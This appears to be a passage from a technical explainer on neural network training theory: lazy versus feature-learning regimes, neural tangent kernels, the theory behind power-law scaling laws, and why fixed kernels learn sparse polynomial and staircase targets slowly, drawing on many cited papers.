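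A scaling argument explains the boundary between lazy training and feature learning. At the start of training, the input to each hidden unit changes at a rate of about 1/(α√N), where α is the output scale and N is the width. A lazy run takes a time of order one to fit the data, whatever the width. If α√N is much larger than one, training ends before the hidden units change noticeably. If α√N is much smaller than one, the hidden units change by an amount of order one before the output is large enough to fit the answers, and the kernel changes with them.

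The measured kernels followed this pattern. In the lazy regime, the relative change ‖Kₜ − K₀‖/‖K₀‖ scaled as 1/(α√N). It was about one at the boundary and scaled roughly as (α√N)^(−1.3) below it. Below the boundary, the time taken to halve the loss also became proportional to α√N, much as the error in the one-weight example halves sooner at small α.

So far this agrees with Chizat and colleagues. The comparison of test errors was less favorable to feature learning.

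| Network | Images | Regime with the lower test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters, CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST reduced to its 10 main directions of variation | Feature learning, by a small margin |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear, with the best result at an intermediate α |

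In four of the five fully connected cases, the kernel changed a great deal at small α, and the network had a higher test error than the frozen kernel on the same data. These networks learned features under Bordelon and colleagues' Definition A, but the change had negative feature usefulness.

Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, reports the same split between architectures across several studies and offers an explanation. Fully connected networks are good at learning to ignore irrelevant directions in the input, such as x₂ in the two-weight example when the target is x₁, but bad at learning to ignore small deformations of an image, which rarely change what it shows. When a task requires ignoring such deformations, a fully connected network that adapts its features may overfit, and a kernel method can be the better choice. Convolutional networks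 can learn to ignore deformations, so they gain more from adapting their features.

The experiments of Geiger and colleagues have two limits. They used 10,000 training images, fewer than the full datasets contain, and they grouped the classes at random, so the two categories had no natural meaning. In later work on a convolutional network and MNIST, the same group varied the number of training examples P. Feature learning gave the lower error at every P they tried, and its advantage grew with P, since its error fell roughly as P^(−1/2), compared with P^(−1/3) in the lazy regime.

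The boundary also complicates comparisons between networks of different widths, because widening a network at fixed α raises α√N and can move it from feature learning into lazy training. Geiger and colleagues had earlier found that when they averaged the outputs of many networks to remove the effect of random initialization, test error was lowest at a finite width and rose again in wider networks. They attribute this rise to the shift into lazy training rather than to overfitting.

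Varying the output scale has since become a standard experimental technique, including in work on grokking. Researchers can also test the learned features separately by freezing the kernel at the end of a run and training again with it, as Geiger and colleagues did.

### Do whole layers move in a lazy network?

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the premise that features stay fixed in the lazy regime. They accept that single hidden units barely move in a very wide network, but argue that a layer, which consists of many units, still moves as a whole. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of the English text corpus text8 and measured ‖hₜ − h₀‖, the distance between the last hidden layer's activations at time t and at the start. This distance averaged 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at 30,000. They also give a proof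 that the inner product of two inputs' hidden activations changes during training.

A layer can move a considerable distance and still be almost unchanged relative to its size. In the lazy regime, each of the layer's N activations changes by about 1/√N. The squared changes are each about 1/N and sum to about one, so the whole layer moves a distance of about one at any width. The activations are of order one, so the layer's starting length is about √N, and its relative change is only about 1/√N.

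| Width | Change in each unit | Change in the whole layer | Starting length of the layer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The same distinction applies to the proof about inner products. The inner product of two layers of length √N is of order N, and moving each layer a distance of one can change it by only about √N. The inner product does vary during training, as the proof shows, but its relative change goes to zero as the network widens. The tangent kernel contains this inner product divided by N, so this part of the kernel stays fixed in the limit.

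This small change is enough to alter the output because gradient descent moves the layer's activations almost entirely in the direction of the output weights. For most other purposes, such as training a new output layer on a different task, the activations are nearly the same as before.

The measurements on text8 don't follow the lazy pattern. In that pattern, tripling the width would leave the change in the layer about the same and reduce the change in individual units. Instead, the layer's change doubled, and the largest change in any single unit rose from 0.096 to 0.138. Dividing the layer's change by √N gives a typical change per unit of 0.049 at the smaller width and 0.061 at the larger. St-Arnaud and colleagues do not report the layer's starting length, which is needed to calculate the relative change. If the starting activations were of similar size at both widths, the relative change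 did not shrink.

That would be evidence that these two networks had not reached the lazy regime, or that the wider one had trained further, but not that features evolve in networks that have reached the lazy regime. St-Arnaud and colleagues also say their analysis keeps the last hidden layer at a finite width while the other layers grow without limit. The relative change in a layer of fixed width can stay constant as the other layers widen, so this limit differs from the one in which all the hidden layers widen together.

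St-Arnaud and colleagues' second objection is to a 2021 experiment by Greg Yang and Edward Hu. In that experiment, word representations from an infinitely wide lazy network scored close to zero on a test of word analogies, while those from a feature-learning network did significantly better. They point out that the network had one hidden layer and a separate input for each word, so the representations of different words were unrelated from the start. With two hidden layers and ReLU units, these representations would be correlated.

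Their formula for the correlation weakens this objection. When every word has its own input, the starting correlation in the second hidden layer of a very wide network is 1/π, or about 0.32, for every pair of different words. "Cat" therefore starts out as close to "dog" as to "Tuesday", and lazy training barely changes those similarities.

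## Loss curves that follow a power law, with fixed and with changing features

The test loss of a neural network often follows a power law. Each tenfold increase in training time, data or model size shrinks the loss by the same factor, measured above a floor that no amount of training removes. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss above that floor forms a straight line. Large models are expensive to train, so developers fit these lines, called neural scaling laws, to small models and extend them to predict how well a larger one will do.

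A model's test loss can follow a power law over many orders of magnitude while its features stay fixed, so steady improvement does not require the model to keep learning new features.

### The power law of a fixed kernel

With fixed features and unlimited data, each mode's error decays along its own exponential, and the loss is the sum L(t) = Σₖ cₖ² exp(−2λₖt). Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied the case in which the eigenvalues and the target's squared weights both decline as powers of the mode's rank k:

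λₖ = k^(−b) and cₖ² = k^(−a), with a > 1

Learning mode k takes a time of about 1/λₖ, or k^b. By time t, training has therefore learned roughly the first t^(1/b) modes and hardly touched the rest. If k* stands for that number of modes, the remaining loss is the target's weight beyond k*:

L(t) ≈ Σ_{k>k*} k^(−a) ≈ k*^(−(a−1)) / (a − 1)

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. Substituting k* = t^(1/b) gives

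L(t) ∝ t^(−(a−1)/b)

With a = 1.5 and b = 2, the exponent is 0.25. Ten times as much training cuts the loss by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8, and halving the loss takes 16 times as much training.

| Training time | Modes learned | Loss as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | 18% |
| 1,000 | about 32 | 10% |
| 10,000 | about 100 | 5.8% |
| 100,000 | about 316 | 3.3% |

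The loss in the circle example, which had only three modes, fell in visible stages. When there are thousands of modes, the stages overlap and the total loss looks like a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, even though no single mode follows one.

Data and model size lead to power laws in a similar way. With P training examples, a fixed kernel can learn roughly the first P modes, and a model with N random features can express roughly N of them. Unless the task is exceptionally easy, the loss that remains after long training is proportional to P^(−(a−1)) when data is the limit and N^(−(a−1)) when model size is. For a = 1.5, ten times as much data cuts the loss by a factor of 3.2.

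Since training time and model size have different exponents, the model also implies a best way to divide computation between them. For b = 2, 1,000 times as much computation should go toward about 100 times as much training and a model 10 times the size. Bordelon and colleagues point out that the best split for language models also favors training over size, but less strongly. In their fixed-feature model, as in practice, larger models learn faster, and a gap between training and test loss builds up gradually when training reuses the same examples. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to early stopping and to penalties on large weights, again with fixed features.

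The power-law eigenvalues can come from the data. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) shows that if the variance of the data along its principal directions declines as a power law, the eigenvalues of random, untrained features decline with the same exponent.

Bordelon and colleagues tested whether real tasks fit this picture by computing the starting kernels of a convolutional network on CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The task was to tell animate from inanimate objects. The eigenvalues fell as k^(−2.0), and the share of the task beyond the first k modes fell as k^(−0.15), so a = 1.15 and b = 2. With these values, the formula predicts that the loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, so halving it would take about a million times as much compute. The linearized networks followed this prediction closely. Ordinary networks,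 whose kernels kept changing, also followed a power law on the same images, but their loss fell considerably faster than fixed features would predict.

### How well frozen kernels classify images

A fixed kernel's test loss could follow a perfect power law even if the kernel classifies poorly, so its accuracy matters too. The linearized convolutional networks that Chizat and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 reached at most 62 percent accuracy, partly because their training was unfinished. Computing the kernel exactly and solving the regression directly avoids the problem of unfinished training.

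In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) computed the kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks exactly. The kernel of an 11-layer network classified 77 percent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, 5 to 6 percentage points fewer than the same architecture at finite width. For a fair comparison, they trained the finite network without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) or batch normalization (rescaling activations during training). They also found that approximating the kernel with random features from networks of practical size greatly reduced accuracy.

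*Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reports that a later kernel did better, reaching 89 percent and matching AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network from 2012. This kernel describes an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer trains, so its features are random in the everyday sense as well. The improvement came from building knowledge about images into the kernel, for example by averaging over small shifts, and from adding mirror images to the training set.

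In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the computation over many machines and expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered copies of its images. Their best kernel reached 91.2 percent accuracy. The table compares their kernels with the most accurate trained network they list of each type, all with data augmentation. The network figures come from earlier papers, so the training conditions do not match exactly.

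| Architecture | Frozen kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 91.2% | 96.0% |

Pooling averages a feature over neighboring positions in the image. The choice of architecture changes accuracy by up to 27 percentage points, whereas training the features adds about 5. But at this level of accuracy, that 5-point gap means the best kernel makes more than twice as many errors as the matching network. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the kernel scored 79.4 percent and the network scored 89.8 percent.

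On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a frozen kernel reached 44.7 percent, between the published results of 43.1 and 45.4 percent for two modern networks trained without augmentation. On a benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations in a viral protein, kernels beat the best reported method on three of six tests.

Adlam and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. The kernels' test losses followed power laws over four to five orders of magnitude, and the more elaborate kernels had larger exponents. A better choice of fixed features can therefore make the loss curve steeper.

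### A network and its own kernel as the data grow

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, removed this ambiguity by comparing a network only with its own kernels. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M and measured how its classification error, the share of test images it labeled wrongly, fell as the training set grew. They did the same with two fixed kernels, the network's kernel at the start of training and the kernel of an infinitely wide version of the network. All three used the same loss and optimizer. The exponents describe classification error rather than the loss.

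| Model | Exponent | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-width kernel | 0.185 | 65% | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 61% | 26 times as much |
| Network | 0.307 | 49% | 10 times as much |

These differences in exponent matter more as the dataset grows. With 1,000 times the data, the infinite-width kernel's error would fall to 23 percent of its original value and the network's to 12 percent, if the power laws held that far. Vyas and colleagues prefer to compare exponents rather than performance at one dataset size, because the ranking of two models can flip as the data grow. A kernel that nearly matches a network's accuracy on a small training set may fall far behind on a larger one.

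The network kept its advantage over the kernel under several changes to the set-up. Its exponent was 0.276 at a quarter of the original width and 0.279 at 16 times that width. A learning rate three times as high raised the exponent to 0.333, and one a tenth as high reduced it to 0.262, still well above the kernel's 0.213. The network also stayed ahead when it was trained without momentum, with each step computed from the whole training set, or until convergence instead of being stopped early.

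Vyas and colleagues compared the network only with its own kernels, so a different fixed kernel might have done better. They also studied kernels taken during and after training. They found a similar pattern in a second task, deciding whether a photographed house number is odd or even, but they do not claim that every task and architecture behaves this way.

A likely reason the finite-width kernel did worse than the infinite-width one is that a finite network's starting kernel depends on its random weights. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) isolated this effect by training ReLU networks from many random starts to fit polynomials. Lazy networks always had a higher test error than the infinite-width kernel. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks with different starting weights removed much of the gap, so much of the extra error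 came from the random start.

Networks in the feature-learning regime had lower error than the infinite-width kernel over a middle range of dataset sizes. With enough data, their error also levelled off, and the kernel did better. On these tasks, variation between random initializations began to dominate the error at a number of examples proportional to the square root of the width, and stronger feature learning raised that number. A flattening curve can therefore mean that the network is too narrow, even if its features are still useful and changing.

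### When changing features improve the exponent

These experiments show that networks can improve faster than their kernels, but not which tasks this happens on. Bordelon and colleagues answer this with the solvable model from the first section, in which γ sets how fast the features evolve. They divide tasks into hard and easy ones by the size of the weights that a fixed-feature model would need.

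As the circle example showed, small features need large weights: the weight on mode k has to reach cₖ/√λₖ. With power-law eigenvalues and targets, the sum of the squared weights is

Σₖ cₖ²/λₖ = Σₖ k^(b−a)

If a is greater than b + 1, this sum is finite and the task is easy. Otherwise the sum is infinite and the task is hard, because a fixed-feature model can keep reducing its error only if its weights grow without limit. With fixed features, the loss curve has exponent β = (a − 1)/b, which is above 1 for easy tasks and below 1 for hard ones.

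On a hard task, the growing weights make the features grow too, which enlarges the kernel and speeds up learning. Suppose that the loss falls as t^(−χ). Bordelon and colleagues show that the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ). A mode's progress depends on the kernel's size multiplied by the time, so training reaches mode k when

λₖ t^(2−χ) ≈ 1

The same tail argument as before now gives a loss proportional to t^(−β(2−χ)). For the two descriptions of the loss to agree, χ must equal β(2 − χ), and so

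χ = 2β / (1 + β)

On an easy task, the weights approach finite values and the kernel stops growing. A larger but constant kernel shortens the time needed to learn each mode by a constant factor. This lowers the loss but leaves its exponent at β.

| Exponent with fixed features (β) | Exponent with changing features | Loss cut from ten times the training, fixed | Loss cut from ten times the training, changing |
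|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 32-fold | 32-fold |

Feature learning nearly doubles the exponent on the hardest tasks, and its advantage disappears as β approaches 1. In the example with a = 1.5 and b = 2, halving the loss takes about 6 times as much training instead of 16. On the CIFAR-5M task with a = 1.15 and b = 2, the exponent for training time would rise from 0.075 to 0.14.

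The steeper slope takes over only after a time of about γ^(−1/(1−χ)), which is roughly 2,000 in the model's units for γ = 0.01 and χ = 0.4. Until then, the loss follows the fixed-feature law even though the features are already changing. Feature changes do not affect the exponent for model size, because the evolving features remain combinations of the N original ones.

Bordelon and colleagues tested the theory on four-layer networks of width 512 that learned functions on a circle. With ReLU units, these networks have b = 2, and a target whose wave amplitudes fall as k^(−0.75) has a = 1.5, as in the example above. They varied the targets and the nonlinearity to produce different values of β, and the loss closely followed the predicted exponents, including on easy tasks where feature learning should not change the slope.

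Convolutional networks also followed the prediction on a synthetic dataset of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, they matched it at first and then improved faster than predicted. One possible reason is that real networks can also build features that are not linear combinations of the original ones.

The theory assumes a squared loss, plain stochastic gradient descent and fresh examples at every step. Large language models usually train with a different loss and optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight. The experiment by Vyas and colleagues reused a fixed training set, so the formula does not directly predict their exponents either. Still, Bordelon and colleagues note that most real datasets appear to be hard in this sense. If so, fixed-kernel theories will usually underestimate how fast a network's loss falls with training.

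### Smooth curves made of sudden steps

In the fixed-kernel derivation, a power law results from many gradual exponentials. It can also result when a model learns features abruptly, one at a time.

Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, constructed a target with two layers of structure. Each hidden feature is a polynomial of degree q in d input variables, and the target combines the squares of these features with strengths that decline as i^(−s) for feature i. Their learning method looks for the features as the strongest directions in a matrix computed from the training data. Random noise in this matrix has a size of about √(d^q/n), where n is the number of examples. A feature becomes detectable when its strength exceeds the noise, which requires

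n ≈ d^q · i^(2s)

up to a constant. They proved that, for high-dimensional inputs, the method recovers a feature above this threshold and misses it below. If the strengths fall as 1/i, the tenth feature needs 100 times as much data as the first. Adding up the squared strengths of the undetected features gives an error proportional to n^(−1/2).

A fixed kernel with a = 1.5 has the same exponent for data, so we can't tell the two mechanisms apart from the slope alone. They do differ in how much data they need to make progress. On the two-layer target, standard kernels that treat all input directions alike need more than about d^(2q) examples, while the layered method needs about d^q. With 100 inputs (d = 100) and polynomials of degree two (q = 2), that is about 100 million examples compared with 10,000, ignoring constants.

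In simulations with up to 800 inputs, the method recovered the features in the predicted order, with smoother steps than in the theory. The method is an algorithm designed for this layered structure with Gaussian inputs, not ordinary gradient descent. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues argue from earlier work that gradient-based training would naturally lead to a similar procedure.

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, obtained a comparable result for training time. They showed that when a network starts with very small weights, many kinds of layer, including attention and convolutional layers, have approximately the same form, which is quadratic in the weights. When the data have a suitable structure, the strengths of the modes follow an equation that ecologists use for competing populations. A mode that starts near zero grows in proportion to its size, so it stays small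 for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off.

Smaller starting weights spread these rises further apart, so the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. If there are many modes and their rises overlap, the same dynamics produce a power law. This account explains how the loss changes during a single training run, but not how the final loss depends on model size or the amount of data.

The mechanism may not matter for forecasting the loss as long as the conditions stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes failed extrapolations to changes in those conditions, such as a new data mixture, a different optimizer or architecture, or new multi-step behavior. One cannot tell from an accurate forecast of the loss which feature a model will learn next, or whether it will learn any.

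### Similar exponents with opposite changes inside

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, measured the tangent kernel in networks whose loss followed a power law. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one set of experiments they widened the network while keeping a small training set fixed, and in the other they enlarged the training set while keeping a small network fixed. The test loss fell with an exponent of about 0.5 in both.

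Each kernel's trace is the sum of its eigenvalues and measures its overall size. Its effective rank measures how many modes share that total. The effective rank equals exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the kth eigenvalue divided by the trace, so ten equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 10. The circle kernel has six modes, counting sine waves, but its effective rank is 2.7 because two modes account for most of the trace.

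| Measurement | Wider network | More data |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the test loss | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Effective rank at the lowest test loss | rises | falls |
| Trace before training | rises | stays the same |
| Growth of the trace relative to the fall in log training loss | stays the same | rises |

The loss curves for increasing width and increasing data were nearly identical, but the kernel changed in opposite ways. Wider networks spread learning over more modes, while networks trained on more data concentrated it in fewer. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that a small network cannot represent everything in a large dataset and does best by keeping only the most useful directions.

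The shape of the hidden layer's spectrum can show a change that the loss curve does not. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, solved the training of a very wide two-layer linear network exactly. The variance of the inputs in the k-th direction falls as k^(−p), and the strength of the target in that direction falls as k^(−r). Before training, the hidden layer's spectrum has the same exponent as the inputs, p. In the lazy regime, training does not change this exponent.

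In the feature-learning regime, the exponent for the stronger modes can first rise toward 3p + r and then fall to p + r if mainly the first layer has changed, or to p + r/2 if both layers have. For p = r = 1, it would start at 1, rise toward 4, and then fall to 2 or 1.5. The weakest modes keep the original exponent throughout. Simulations of nonlinear networks showed similar changes. A change in the spectrum's exponent during training is therefore a sign of feature learning, but a power-law spectrum alone is not, since untrained networks can have one too.

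### At what width does feature learning fade?

If widening a network eventually makes it lazy, a scaling law for model size could begin with networks whose features change and continue with networks whose features stay nearly fixed. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for this transition by measuring how much the kernel's trace grew during training, relative to its starting value. In the wider networks, this ratio fell roughly as the width to the power −0.7 or −0.8. In most cases, the decline began at about the width where the effective rank stopped rising. The researchers took that width as the largest that supports feature learning and estimated it at about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

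For comparison, Nikolaou and colleagues give widths of 14,336 for the corresponding layers of the language model Mistral-7B and 18,432 to 73,728 for Google's Gemma models. Their experiments used small fully connected networks and little data, and they say that the estimates do not carry over directly to transformers, the architecture behind language models, so the comparison does not show that those models have stopped learning features. The transition was also less clear in their shallower network on CIFAR-10, where the effective rank levelled off well before the trace ratio began to fall.

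The estimate also depends on how the network scales its output. Nikolaou and colleagues used a standard initialization that leads to a fixed kernel at infinite width, unlike the 1/N scaling described earlier.

The amount of data probably matters too. When Vyas and colleagues widened their networks with only 1,000 or 4,000 training examples, the test error eventually rose toward that of the infinite-width kernel. With much larger training sets, a network 16 times the original width still improved faster than the kernel. They point out that networks are equivalent to kernels only when their width is much greater than the number of training examples, while in most practical networks it is much smaller. Language models train on far more data than these networks, so a threshold measured on a small dataset may be well below the threshold for a language model.

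## Sparse polynomials and parities: targets that fixed features learn slowly or not at all

On power-law tasks, a fixed kernel improves slowly but steadily. It can do far worse on a target that depends on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input, such as the product of three of the input's hundred coordinates. On such targets, the test loss can fall even when the network misses most of the relevant directions. It can also stay flat while useful features form.

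### Counting the examples a fixed kernel needs

Let the input have d independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be the product of k of them. There are about d^k/k! such products. They are orthonormal, so knowing the value of one doesn't help predict any other.

A fixed-kernel model trained on P examples predicts with a weighted sum of P functions, one for each training input. These functions span at most P dimensions, which the M possible products have to share. Averaged over all M products, the model therefore captures at most a fraction P/M of the target's variance, so its average test error is at least 1 − P/M of that variance.

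| Target, with 100 inputs | Possible products | Minimum examples for an error of 0.5 | Minimum examples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Product of two | 4,950 | 2,475 | 4,455 |
| Product of three | 161,700 | 80,850 | 145,530 |

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, prove a more general version that covers any fixed feature map. The result is an average over products because a kernel built around x₁x₂x₃ can learn that product from one example, though it is useless for the other 161,699. A kernel with no preferred direction gives every product of the same degree the same eigenvalue, so it learns none of them more easily than the others.

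This agrees with the learning curves on a sphere in the second section, where each additional degree took about d times as many examples. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) proves that width limits the degree in a similar way, even with unlimited data. If the number of hidden units lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), random features can fit only polynomials of degree up to ℓ. The linearized network, which has about d times as many adjustable weights, can fit polynomials up to degree ℓ+1.

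The data contain enough information to do much better. If the answers have no noise, each random example rules out about half of the wrong triples. After 25 examples, the expected number of wrong triples left is about 0.005. The difficulty is finding the right triple without checking them all.

Gradient descent on a network can fall between these extremes. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) studies polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions among d inputs, and gives a training procedure that needs about d²r + dr^p examples. A fixed kernel needs about d^p. Ignoring constants, with 100 inputs and three relevant directions, the procedure needs about 33,000 examples for a cubic, compared with a million for the kernel. For degree four, it needs 38,000 compared with 100 million. At degree two it has no advantage, because the kernel needs only 10,000.

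The result requires a condition on the target, roughly that its second-degree part involves every relevant direction. The same paper constructs targets that violate this condition, for which gradient descent on any network of reasonable size needs at least about d^(p/2) examples. When the condition holds, the learned features can also be reused to learn a new polynomial of the same directions. Only the output layer needs retraining, and the number of examples required does not depend on d.

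### A test loss that drops and then stalls

Suppose the target has a linear and a cubic part:

y = 2x₁ + x₁x₂x₃

The linear part accounts for 80 percent of the variance and the cubic part for 20 percent. Suppose a fixed kernel has equal total strength in degrees one, two and three. With 100 inputs, its eigenvalue is 1/100 for each single input, 1/4,950 for each pair and 1/161,700 for each triple. Without noise or a ridge, the kernel regression formula from the second section gives the following learning curve.

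| Training examples | Share of the linear part recovered | Share of the cubic part recovered | Test loss, relative to its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.02% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.3% | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 4% | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 99.96% | 59% | 0.09 |

With 1,000 examples, the test loss has fallen by three quarters, but the predictions hardly depend on the product of x₂ and x₃. Increasing the data to 10,000 examples barely changes the loss. It stays above 0.20, the error of the best linear predictor, because the unlearned cubic part acts as noise.

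A very wide lazy network behaves the same way. More training does not help much. With unlimited data, the cubic part takes about 1,600 times as long to learn as the linear part, in proportion to the ratio of their eigenvalues. The early curve alone would be good evidence that the model predicts well, but no evidence that it had found the second and third inputs.

### Quadratic targets with random, linearized and trained features

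Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, measured what full training adds on a target simple enough to solve exactly. Each input had 450 independent Gaussian coordinates, and the target was a quadratic function, b₀ + xᵀBx. The eigenvalues of B give the target's curvature along different directions, and all were positive, but some were much larger than others.

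They trained two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input in three ways: training only the output weights on top of random features, training the linearized network, and training the full network. They assumed unlimited data, so any remaining error came from the model rather than from a shortage of examples.

Let ρ be the number of hidden units N divided by the number of inputs d, and let t = (Tr B)²/(d‖B‖²). This t equals one when the target curves equally in every direction and is smaller when a few directions dominate. As a share of the target's variance, the remaining error in high dimensions is

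- 1 − tρ/(1 + ρ) for random features,
- (1 − ρ)² + tρ(1 − ρ) for the linearized network if ρ is below one, and zero otherwise,
- for full training, the share of the sum of B's squared eigenvalues that lies outside the N largest.

Ghorbani and colleagues drew the curvatures from an exponential distribution, which makes t about 0.5. Their simulations agreed closely with the formulas, which give these errors:

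| Hidden units | Random features | Linearized network | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 225 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 450 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,500 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The fully trained network turns its hidden units toward the directions in which the target curves most. Its 225 units cover the half of the directions with the most curvature, which accounts for 97 percent of the target's variance. The linearized network can fit the target only along the random directions of its starting weights, so its 225 units cover an arbitrary half, but its error still falls by 62 percent.

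Once the network has as many hidden units as inputs, the random directions span the whole space and the linearized network's disadvantage disappears. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that quadratic targets are the most favorable case for linearized training. They expect the gap to persist in wider networks for polynomials of degree three or higher, which a linearized network cannot fit with a number of units proportional to d.

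Random features do badly here mainly because their directions are unrelated to the target. Drawing the random weights with a covariance proportional to B reduces the error for 4,500 units from 0.55 to about 0.05, even though the features still never change. Fixed features can therefore work well on such a target, but someone has to know its important directions beforehand.

### What one gradient step does to the features

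A single step of gradient descent supplies some of this knowledge. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, trained the hidden weights of a two-layer network for one step, froze them, and then fitted the output weights to fresh data by ridge regression. The target was a nonlinear function of one direction, σ*(β · x), with Gaussian inputs. The number of examples, the input dimension and the number of hidden units all grew in proportion.

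In this setting, the starting features cannot beat the best linear predictor, and neither can the starting tangent kernel or any standard kernel without a preferred direction. Ba and colleagues proved that the first gradient is almost a matrix of rank one, proportional to

(Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ) aᵀ

where a is the vector of output weights. Every hidden unit therefore moves along the same input direction, the sum of the training inputs weighted by their answers. With enough data, this direction approaches β, provided that the target has a linear part. In the example with y = 2x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the step would point toward x₁, since the average of y times any other input is zero.

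The effect on test error depends on the step size. If the learning rate stays constant as the network grows, each weight changes very little relative to its starting value. The new features align with the target and lower the test error, but Ba and colleagues proved that the model still cannot beat the best linear predictor. The same limit holds after any fixed number of such steps. The improvement also shrinks to zero when the network is much wider than the input.

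If the learning rate instead grows as √N, each hidden unit's output changes by about as much as its starting size. One such step is enough to beat the linear predictor for some combinations of target and nonlinearity, but probably not for most. When both are the error function erf, a smooth S-shaped curve, the error falls in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of examples.

A network's features can change usefully without the network learning the nonlinear part of its task. After the small step, the features have moved in the right direction and reduced the test loss, but the network's predictions are no better than a linear function's.

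### Staircases: when one part of a target reveals the next

After the first step has found x₁, further training can use it to find other inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, introduced a family of targets for which this works particularly well. The simplest is the staircase function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯xₖ

in which each term adds one input to the previous term. They trained a five-layer residual network on inputs of 30 random signs. It learned the staircase with k = 10 almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of degree. Trained with the same settings on the last term alone, a product of ten inputs, it made no progress at all.

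The gradient explains the difference. While the network's output is still small, a hidden unit's weight on input xⱼ changes in proportion to

E[ y σ′(w · x) xⱼ ]

where E is the average over inputs. Suppose that all the hidden weights start close to zero. Then σ′ is nearly constant, and the average is nonzero only for x₁, which appears alone in the target. As w₁ grows, σ′(w · x) begins to vary with x₁, approximately as σ′(0) + σ″(0)w₁x₁. For the staircase, the average for x₂ then becomes σ″(0)w₁, thanks to the term x₁x₂, so w₂ starts to grow. Once w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero, the term x₁x₂x₃ produces a gradient for w₃ in the same way.

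Without the middle term, the target is x₁ + x₁x₂x₃. The average for x₂ is then zero however large w₁ becomes, because it still contains a factor of x₃, which averages to zero. The average for x₃ is also zero, because it contains a factor of x₂, so neither weight can grow until the other has.

Abbe and colleagues' 2022 paper generalizes this into a condition called the merged-staircase property. A target has this property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input to those in the earlier products. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

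| Target | Merged staircase? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ | Yes | Each term adds one input |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Yes | The last term adds none |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | No | The last term adds two |
| x₁x₂x₃ | No | The only term adds three |

They proved that this property is necessary for a wide two-layer network to learn a target from a number of fresh examples proportional to d, under the output scaling that lets features change. It is also nearly sufficient, except for targets with special symmetries. For example, if the target is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, the network cannot learn which of x₃ and x₄ multiplies x₁ and which multiplies x₂. A fixed-feature method needs on the order of d^k examples for any target of degree k, whether or not it is a staircase.

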